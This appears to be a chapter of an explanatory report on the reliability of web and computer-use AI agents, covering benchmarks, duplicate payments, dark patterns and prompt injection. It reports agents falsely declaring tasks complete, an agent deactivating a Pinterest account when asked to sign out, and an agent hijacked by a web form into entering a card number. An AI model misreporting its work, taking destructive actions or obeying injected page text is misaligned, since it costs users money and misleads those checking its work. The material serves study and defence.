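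Most developers report only the success rate, so Akkil and colleagues also recorded how long each task took. Runs lasted from 29 seconds to nearly 23 minutes, and failed attempts tended to take longer than successful ones.

### Tasks that change something

Most WebVoyager tasks require the agent to find a piece of information, but users may also want an agent to change something on a site, such as cancelling a booking. Web Bench, which the companies Halluminate and Skyvern released in 2025, separates these two kinds of task. Some of its 5,750 tasks, which cover 452 live sites, only require reading, such as finding a price. Others require the agent to log in, fill in a form or delete an entry.

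Agents did much worse on tasks that change something than on tasks that only involve reading. Skyvern sells a web agent, so it has a stake in the results, but the gap makes sense. To change a delivery address, an agent has to find the right page, as it would for a reading task, but it also has to sign in, fill in the form and save it.

*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) tested changes to settings in more detail. The researchers gave agents 138 security and privacy tasks on 28 live websites, such as turning off marketing cookies or signing out old sessions. Most tasks required a real user account. Before each run, software logged in if necessary and put the relevant setting in a known position. The researchers tested on-off switches from both starting positions, which brought the total to 200 tests. Three AI models graded the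 runs.

Gemini-3-Pro, one of the stronger of the eight models, succeeded 84.5% of the time when its instructions included where to find the setting, and 82.5% when they didn't. The smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate dropped by 16.5% without those directions. Both models are now old, and these scores are a poor guide to how Gemini 4 would perform.

The study's design is still useful because it exposed a mistake that a simpler test would have missed. Agents handled links and ordinary buttons reliably but often failed on switches. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed half of the tasks that involved one. The models also tended to act even when the setting was already correct. An agent that flips every switch it is told to turn off succeeds when the switch starts on and fails when it starts off, so it passes half of the tests. A benchmark that always started with the switch on would have given this agent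 a perfect score, even though it would have turned off some of its users' privacy protections.

The researchers left out banks and other sites that need sensitive personal details, and sites that require a second login step. Their results therefore don't cover many of the accounts where a wrong click does the most harm.

All failures also count equally in a success rate. When the researchers told Gemini-2.5-Flash to sign out of Pinterest, it deactivated the account, which counts the same as giving up on the first page. A separate measure of harm is more informative, and OpenAI has one for computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because OpenAI picked the tasks for their difficulty, the percentages don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They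 do suggest a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, even though the two models' BrowseComp scores were only about one point apart.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability of getting through n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 30-step task about 74% of the time:

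0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 74% of 30-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A small improvement in each step can produce a large one in the whole task: raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises success over 30 steps to 97%. To complete 95% of 30-step tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.83% of its steps right, or make roughly one error in 600 steps.

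This calculation assumes that any error makes the task fail, which is often false. An agent that opens the wrong menu can see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back. If it recovers from four out of five errors, only 0.2% of its steps result in an uncorrected error, and it completes 94% of 30-step tasks instead of 74%. Whether it can recover depends on the step. The traveller buying train tickets to Graz can correct the date on a search form, but not after paying for a non-refundable fare.

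Steps are not independent either. An agent that misreads "leaving after four" as "arriving after four" may carry out every later click correctly and still buy the wrong tickets. A fault in the harness can also affect a whole run, as when a scaling error misplaced every click in Han's first full run. When errors are concentrated in some tasks like this, the agent may complete more tasks than the formula predicts from its average error rate.

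Steps also differ in difficulty. Typing the name of a station is easier than picking two adjacent seats from a picture, and success may depend mostly on the hardest step. The formula is best used as a warning about long tasks, which still have to be tested.

### Succeeding every time

A benchmark that gives an agent one attempt at each task cannot show whether it would succeed again. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures this as the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts. Researchers at the company Sierra introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. On the retail tasks, it had less than a 25% chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts.

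To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs the agent n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k from the c successful attempts. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the estimate for three attempts is C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56/120, or about 47%. This is the probability that three different attempts drawn at random from the ten were all successes, 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8.

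Cubing the success rate would give 0.8³, or about 51%. With few attempts, this estimate is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its cube by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The benchmark's overall pass^k is the average of the estimates for each task.

The order of these calculations matters, as two imaginary agents show. Agent A always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, while Agent B has an even chance of succeeding each time it tries any task.

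| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Success in all three attempts (pass^3) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Success in all eight attempts (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 50% | 87.5% |

Both agents score 50% on a benchmark that allows one attempt per task. Cubing that score to estimate how often they would succeed on all three of three attempts gives 12.5%, which is right for Agent B but far too low for Agent A.

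The two agents need different kinds of supervision. A user can learn what Agent A is good at and give it only those tasks. Agent B might fill in a form correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so the user has to check it every time. But Agent B is the better choice for finding a rare book, since the user can run it three times and recognise the right answer. That approach doesn't work for payments, because the agent may already have spent the money in a failed attempt.

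Real agents fall somewhere between these two. Ramesh and colleagues ran their tasks repeatedly and found that agents could not solve them consistently. This inconsistency has the greatest consequences for always-on agents with standing tasks. If an agent handles a weekly grocery order with a 98% success rate, and each week is independent of the others, it has only about a 35% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

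Whether attempts are independent depends on what goes wrong. If a shop blocks the agent, it will probably fail every week until something changes, but a second attempt may work if the problem is an advert that occasionally covers the "Order" button. Small tests can miss both kinds of failure. Even a perfect record over 60 attempts, like the one Shopify reported for its checkout tools, is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%.

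Repeating a test on a live account takes care because the agent's actions can change the account. Once an agent has cancelled a subscription, for example, the next attempt has nothing to cancel. Ramesh and colleagues built a browser extension to return each account to its starting state before each attempt.

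## Why agents fail at tasks they can do

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that can do a task don't do it every time. They report that an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of a set of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore succeeded only some of the time on about 42% of the tasks, so a user could not rely on it for those.

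### Repeating the same task

The researchers tested three possible causes: randomness during the run, unclear instructions, and differences between the plans an agent chooses. They had each agent try 361 tasks from OSWorld, the benchmark of short desktop jobs, three times under each condition. Many of the tasks involve office software instead of websites, but the agents use the same loop of screenshots and clicks.

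An average can hide changes in individual tasks, so the researchers also compared each task with itself. McNemar's test counts the tasks that an agent newly completes in all three runs (b) and the tasks that it no longer does (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If a change makes 40 tasks reliable and 20 unreliable, the value is 6.7, which is convincing. If it makes 110 reliable and 90 unreliable, the net gain is again 20 tasks, but the value is only 2.0. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, detects smaller gains, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two.

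The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
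| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

### Randomness during the run

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs can diverge after a single word. At a setting called temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. The researchers tested this setting on three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in every run rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still completed some tasks in some runs but not in others. The setting is free to use, but it can stop an agent from trying something different when its usual approach fails.

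The researchers then changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock, none of which affects the tasks. Only Claude's decline was larger than chance would readily explain. That decline is still surprising, because a human user would hardly notice the changes.

### Instructions with more than one meaning

An agent can fail a task it is able to do because the instruction has more than one reasonable reading. Kimi was told to add a note to a slide and added a comment, but the grader checked for text in the speaker notes. GPT-5 was told to make Times New Roman the default font and changed it for the open document, but the grader required the change to apply to all future documents. If an agent chooses different readings on different runs, it looks inconsistent even though the cause is the ambiguous instruction.

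To measure the effect, the researchers had an AI model rewrite each instruction to include whatever the grader would check, then corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand. All three agents improved, and they improved more when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt. Kimi's score rose by 27.7 points with these explanations, but it rose by half as much when Kimi was told only that it had failed.

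These gains probably overstate what clearer instructions would do for real users, because the rewriting model could see the grader's code, including its mistakes. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines, but the grader accepted only lists of three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, which raised the success rate from 0/3 to 3/3 but would have left a user who wanted five addresses worse off.

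Outside a benchmark, the agent has to notice when it needs to ask the user a question. *AmbiBench* (2026) tested this with agents that operate phone apps. AutoGLM, which could not ask questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none of the tasks with ambiguous instructions. An agent that was worse at operating apps but could ask questions did better on the ambiguous tasks.

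*AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous from missing information in the goal, the context and the constraints. When the Lisbon traveller asks an agent to "sort out the hotel room", the goal is ambiguous because the agent could cancel Friday night or try to move it. If the traveller had given no spending limit, a constraint would be missing, and nothing on the airline's website could supply it.

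Each question takes the user's time and may delay the task until the user answers, so an agent should not ask about everything. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to decide when to ask. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, so about one decision in six was wrong.

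### Plans that change from run to run

An agent can often carry out a clear instruction in several ways, some more fragile than others. It might change a spreadsheet through the menus in one run and by writing code in the next. Giving the agent a fixed plan may not solve this, because a plan written before it has tried the task can be consistently bad. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the three smaller models write a plan from the first screenshot and reuse it in every run, at temperature 0. Qwen returned to roughly its original score, OpenCUA's score changed little, and UI-TARS-1.5 lost most of what it had gained from temperature 0.

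Plans based on experience worked better for two of the three larger models. A separate reviewing model compared earlier successes and failures, then wrote advice and a list of steps for the next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5 completed 65.1% of tasks on every attempt, up from 57.6% with clarified instructions alone. Kimi gained about four percentage points. Claude got worse after the first round and had almost recovered after the second. The researchers suspect this was because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, which can change files without any visible effect on the screen, so the reviewing model missed the changes.

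This remedy requires several runs of the same task and a reliable record of which ones succeeded. The researchers supplied the true outcomes. Weekly grocery orders could provide such a record if someone checks the deliveries, but a single flight booking can't, because it is only one run.

### When the website breaks

Benchmarks usually run on websites that work. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested agents on three existing benchmarks, using software between the agent and the website to delay pages, replace them with error messages or add pop-ups. The agents were based on GPT-4o, now an old model.

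| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 30% |

When the WebArena agent saw an error page, it tended to declare the task impossible instead of reloading the page, as a person usually would. Its runs shortened from an average of 12.6 steps to about three. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its harness sent it to Google when a site failed.

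The researchers then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. With network errors, this brought WebVoyager's success rate back to 41% and WebArena's to 7.1%, but REAL's fell slightly, to 3.6%. The instruction is easy to add, but it clearly doesn't work with every harness. Pop-ups with an ordinary close button caused little trouble. GPT-4o clicked a deceptive pop-up offering free bitcoin, which is manipulation rather than a fault, in 109 of 112 tasks.

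Training is a more expensive remedy. The journal version, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026), reports training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from failures. The model's rate of recovery from errors rose by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, so the result shows that recovery can be taught, but not that the trained model is dependable.

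Newer agents still have trouble with website faults. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice on copies of seven websites, once normally and once with a fault that a competent user could work around. The fault lowered the success rates of six agents, including ones based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell by 10 points. The agents generally coped better with slow pages than with faults that required them to undo an earlier choice or check that a change had gone through.

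### Logins, CAPTCHAs and redesigned pages

A login wall is a page that requires an account before showing anything else. An agent that doesn't recognise it may keep reloading the page or look for the information elsewhere. The agent can hand the browser to the user to log in, but this works only if the user is available, so it is little help when the agent works overnight.

A CAPTCHA can stop an agent in the same way. WebVoyager's agent responds as it does to errors, by going to Google. That may work for finding a fact, but not for returning a parcel to a particular shop. Sometimes the user can help the agent avoid the obstacle. In one task that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified, agents had to copy a researcher's details from Google Scholar into a spreadsheet, and some got stuck on the way to the profile. The rewritten instruction included the profile's address and the exact columns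 to fill in, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

Changed layouts cause less obvious failures. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists harmless reasons why pages vary: operators test two designs on different visitors, translate their sites and rearrange pages for smaller screens. *TimeWarp* (2026) compares versions of the same site from different periods, and the average number of buttons, links and boxes on its shop pages ranges from 4.4 to 34.7.

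An agent that gets lost often repeats the same action. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of runs on unmodified pages contained the same action twice in a row, and over 96% did under the most disruptive changes. A harness can limit repeated actions, as Han's did, but a low limit would also stop an agent that needs to click "next month" five times.

Developers need to change one thing at a time to learn which designs make agents fail. *WebPageBench* (2026) generates variants of a task, nearly all of which replace a single control on the page and leave the instruction unchanged. If success drops on one of these variants, the developer knows which control caused the drop.

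### Why a second click can cost money

Retrying a search is safe. If a page of hotels fails to load, the agent can request it again and lose a few seconds at worst. Engineers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Searching and setting a delivery address are idempotent, but paying usually isn't.

Suppose an agent is booking a non-refundable hotel room for 120 euros. It clicks "Book" at 14:00:00, and at 14:00:30 the browser reports that the site took too long to respond. The agent sensibly opens the list of bookings, finds it empty and clicks "Book" again at 14:00:50. The site confirms a room. But the hotel's server was still processing the first request, and at 14:01:30 it books a second room. The user has paid 240 euros, but the agent has seen only one booking number.

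The error message looks the same whatever happened to the first request:

| First request | List of bookings at 14:00:40 | After a second click |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | Empty | One room |
| Succeeded, but the reply was lost | One room | Two rooms |
| Still in progress | Empty | Two rooms |

Checking whether a request went through before retrying it protects the user if the website's reply was lost. But the agent can't tell a request that never arrived from one that is still in progress, because the list it checks is empty in both cases.

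Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in these situations, using simulated services for payments, email and other tasks. Six leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying, but in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate in the second case, at 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%. The agents called functions instead of clicking, and Li caused the faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often double bookings happen on real websites. But an agent that clicks faces the same difficulty, because it also has only an error message and an account page to go on.

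Waiting longer before the second attempt works if the agent knows how long a request can take. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. Asking a person works better than trusting a list that may be out of date. Agents with no way to check an action usually asked the simulated operator for help, and they produced fewer duplicates than agents that could look at a list. Telling agents to do everything exactly once also helps. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could have prevented them.

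The most effective remedy is an idempotency key, which the website has to support. The key is an identifier sent with a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every action in Li's tests accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has software compute the key from the details of the action, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. An agent that clicks through a website's checkout can't add a key itself, so it depends on the operator having built one in. If the page creates a new key each time it loads, reloading it removes the protection.

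A harness can also make an agent less reliable by automatically resending failed requests, as many programs do. When Li's harness did this without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Agents that try to recover from an error can do other damage besides duplicating actions. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs, mostly in a simulated shop, in which an agent's own code had failed after changing something. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries (range about 16% to 34%) did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. In others, agents emptied a shopping cart the user had filled earlier or ordered the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated actions caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. Blocking every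 identical request would also have blocked legitimate ones, such as putting a product back in the cart after an order was rejected.

### When the agent says it is done

Li found that in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A user who read only the report would have had no reason to check the bank statement.

Agents also report success when they have done too little. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, describes one that was told to save a document as a PDF. It opened the export window and chose PDF, but never clicked the final "Save" button. In a test by Yin and colleagues, an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a copy of Amazon's website. The researchers had set up the site to confirm the return without recording it. The agent declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the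 order, which would have shown that nothing had changed.

Failures of this kind made up 75% of the six agents' classified failures in that study. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. These figures come only from runs with an added fault, and about a sixth of the runs involved a false success message like the one in the Amazon example. They therefore far overstate the problem in ordinary use.

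*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed tasks without such traps, in which agents played customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. Agents claimed success in nearly half of the runs that failed. Most runs succeeded, so if agents reported success in those too, about 12% of all reports of success were false. That percentage is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a report than the share of failures reported as successes.

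Better models may fail less often without reporting their failures more reliably. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs by a strong agent and found that 64 ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. A much smaller model often ran until it hit the 100-step limit, which at least lets the user know that something went wrong.

Asking another AI model to read the record of a run is a poor check. Advani measured how often a judging model rated a false report as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing would give 50%. None of five models exceeded 65% on the customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the models. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. That is accurate enough to pick out runs for a person to review, but not to decide whether a refund went through.

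The website's own records are better evidence. After a purchase, the agent or its harness should reload the order page and compare the product, date, address and total with what the user asked for. It should also count the orders, since the right booking may appear twice. A confirmation email is a second source, because it comes from the seller's system rather than the page the agent just used. In the hotel example, a second email would reveal the second room. For a delayed request, the agent has to check again later, which is easier for an always-on agent than for one that stops after each task.

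These checks take extra steps, and reading the email requires access to the user's inbox. Strict rules about reporting can also stop useful work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a system that required agents to mark their progress. The system ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, and only 1.6% because an agent claimed to be finished too early. Checking the order itself avoids that problem, since an agent may buy the right tickets but forget to report its progress.

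## Websites that mislead or hijack the agent

A web agent receives its user's request and the text of every page it visits as one input, and has to work out which parts to obey. Chen and colleagues call such input "mixed-trust", because it can contain the user's wishes, harmless page text, deceptive offers and text that an attacker controls. The agent acts with the user's logins and money, so anyone who can influence it may be able to spend that money. The influence might come from a shop selling unwanted insurance, a marketplace that ranks products by its own profit, or a stranger who has planted instructions in a review.

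### Pre-ticked boxes, hidden fees and false urgency

A dark pattern is a page design that steers visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, like the pre-ticked travel insurance on the Vienna railway's site. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 tasks with generated pages and 100 with saved copies of real ones. Each task combined a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, with an avoidable trap, such as pre-selected premium delivery.

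On the generated pages, the six agents fell for the traps in 60 to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The agents completed nearly every task once the researchers removed the traps, so the tasks were not too hard. Agents did worst when a page put extra steps in front of the option the user wanted. They fell for covertly added costs in 50 to 86% of attempts, and people did little better, at 55%.

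In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap between agents and people. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and wrote 313 tasks that exposed users to them. Five agents avoided the dark patterns 62 to 68% of the time, compared with 67.5% for 29 people, mostly young and well educated.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents |
|---|---|---|
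| Fee or condition hidden behind a link | 18% | 8–15% |
| Pre-selected extra | 44% | 13–37% |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 47% | 34–52% |
| Advert disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| Fake claim of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |

The wide ranges for adverts probably reflect differences in what each harness showed the model. Agents that saw only screenshots often missed the faint button that closed a pop-up, while agents that also received page code usually found it. But with page code, the harness outlined an advert that imitated a checkout button and left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the model may have taken the advert for the real button.

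The two studies' results differ most on fake popularity claims, which succeeded in 60 to 94% of attempts in the first study and almost never in the second. The study designs probably explain much of this gap. In Guo and colleagues' example, the claim promoted a free trial that the agent could decline. A claim about one of the products the agent is comparing looks more like useful information. Cuvin and colleagues also used an agent's results to make their traps harder to avoid. The percentages therefore depend on the quality of the traps as well as the agents, and neither study gives a rate for the web as a whole.

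Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found that six agents fell for a single dark pattern on the test sites 41% of the time on average. Obvious traps may be less effective against newer models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 handled pop-ups and banners well but continued to the checkout when the price had changed along the way.

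### Do stronger models resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable to these traps. The traps caught the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model, in 38.5% of attempts and the largest in 73.7%. More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With little reasoning, it treated an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With much more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later bought the fryer, reasoning that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product".

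A weak agent can avoid a trap because it fails before reaching it. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. In about half of its attempts, the smallest model neither completed the task nor triggered the trap. Counting only triggered traps therefore overstates how well it resisted them.

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested in *CAVEAT* whether sales techniques stop agents from buying the product that best fits a user's request. They built nine mock marketplaces, and each request had exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with eight sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees disclosed late and urgent messages. The product information was accurate in both versions, and agents could find it before buying. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral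 runs and 17.3% of runs with the techniques.

Newer models bought the best product more often. In the general store, with the techniques on and little reasoning, GPT-5 never did, GPT-5.5 did 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did 51.7% of the time. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 90%. These results are better evidence than the trap counts that progress in models helps, because an agent that fails to shop can still avoid traps but can't buy the best product.

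The improvement disappeared in a bigger store. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques. In all 50, it bought an acceptable product from the first page. These tests are deliberately severe, since all eight techniques operate at once and never favour the best product. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may resist the techniques better.

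### What a badge or a better position is worth

A marketplace can influence an agent without deceiving it, by choosing which products to put first. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to choose a good product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing positions and badges and making small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

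They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product j has an attractiveness U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and other qualities. The probability that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

If a badge adds β to a product's attractiveness, its probability of selection rises from p to

p′ = p·exp(β) / [1 − p + p·exp(β)]

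For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06, which raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3%. The same badge raises a 10% chance to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's attractiveness fell by 1.623 times the logarithm of its price, so the badge offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(1.06/1.623), or about 1.92. Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore choose a $96 lamp with the badge as often as the same lamp at $50 without it, if the estimated effect of price holds over so large an increase.

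Position mattered about as much, but its effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 selected a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 selected products in the left-hand column more often. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, so a routine update could change which sellers make sales.

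Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Telling them to ignore position and put price first worked better and also weakened the effect of the badge, though some position bias remained. Users can therefore protect themselves a little by saying what they want. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain list of products instead of a page, so a direct interface such as WebMCP would not remove it by itself.

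A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, but the position that comes with the label attracts agents much more than the label deters them. In *CAVEAT*, sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of buying the best product from 100% to 63.3%, the largest effect of any single technique. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Agents had already looked at the product in 45 of the 60 runs before the move, so the better position did more than get it noticed.

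Sellers can also reword their product descriptions to appeal to buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite descriptions, with instructions not to invent features. On average, a rewritten product's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

### The first offer wins

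The order in which offers arrive can also affect an agent's choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents sent them offers by message. In a test of the order of offers, the customers' agents chose the first one 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third.

The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, at 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%), but still large. A guesthouse owner who replies after dinner would often lose to a hotel whose software replies at once, even if the guesthouse made the better offer.

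When a search gave the agents 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first page of 88, which suggests that stopping too early is still a problem.

### Prompt injection

Dark patterns target people, but they also affect agents that use the same pages. In prompt injection, an attacker targets the agent itself by placing text where the agent will read it and mistake it for instructions. The attacker doesn't have to own the website, because the agent also reads reviews, adverts, emails and sellers' descriptions. Developers can train a model to give its user's words priority, but the model still has to judge each piece of text and can make mistakes.

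Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, measured how often websites mislead or hijack agents. They tested six configurations of open-source harnesses with seven models each, as well as commercial systems from Anthropic and Google. They paired every attack with a harmless version of the same task, and counted a failed attack as resistance only if the agent could complete the harmless version. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't do the task at all might have been counted as resistant.

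| System | Prompt injection succeeded | Deceptive page succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source harnesses, all models | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |

The commercial systems did better, but an attack that works one time in six is still dangerous when the agent can use a saved payment card. Both systems ran on their providers' lighter models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the rates may not apply to the leading models. The attacks took place on test pages, so they don't show how often agents encounter prompt injections in ordinary use.

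### How much depends on the harness

With GPT-4o as the model, the harness Agent-E resisted 84% of all attacks and Skyvern 2.0 only 43%. Skyvern 2.0 also completed the most tasks, so a user who chose it for its abilities would have got one of the least secure harnesses. A model that refuses most harmful requests from users can still be hijacked by a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 3% of such requests but followed 36% of the instructions injected into web pages.

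Some harnesses divide the work between several models, which can make an injection look more trustworthy. One model summarises a page, including the attacker's instruction, and the next treats the summary as part of the user's plan. When Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E's planning model the user's original request as well, the share of remaining web attacks stopped at that stage rose from 19% to 44%. Removing a reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0 lowered the equivalent share from 71% to 54%. Showing Agent-E whole pages instead of filtered ones reduced the share stopped at the reading stage from 57% to 51%, but each comparison used a sample of 100 tasks, so this small difference could easily be chance.

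Some of the pages used only a field or button unrelated to the task, with no injected text or deceptive message. For instance, a form for choosing courses asked for a credit card number, which an agent could fill in like any other field. With the SeeAct harness, these pages succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for pages with explicit injections. An obvious command sometimes made the model more cautious, but an ordinary-looking field had fewer signs of an attack.

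A safeguard can also fail when an agent repeats a task. Skyvern 1.0 had instructions not to provide sensitive information when it filled in a job application that asked for a card number. It refused at first, but it did not notice that the form had gone through, so it kept trying under the same instructions and eventually entered the number.

### What the defences achieve and cost

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's instructions, which is easy to add but helps only modestly. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, general advice about dark patterns reduced their effect by 12% on average. Ersoy and colleagues achieved a reduction of about 32% with step-by-step directions for avoiding one particular pattern, but such directions help only if someone knows about the pattern in advance.

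A second model can check each page and warn the agent about suspicious elements. This reduced the effect of dark patterns by 28.6% on average, but it requires extra processing for every page. It helped most with false urgency and much less with misleading wording. Some agents were still manipulated after receiving a correct warning. Classifiers that look for injected commands would also miss a form with an unnecessary card field, because it contains no command.

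Changing how the agent decides can achieve more. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave it a tool to check whether it had searched enough and established the facts before it bought anything. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of buying the best product rose from 11.7% to 66.7%, but runs took 2.6 times as long. When the agent received the same advice only as a prompt, runs took 2.2 times as long and the rate reached 30%, so the extra time alone does not explain the gain. The method also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached 4.2% with it, and 22.9% after special training.

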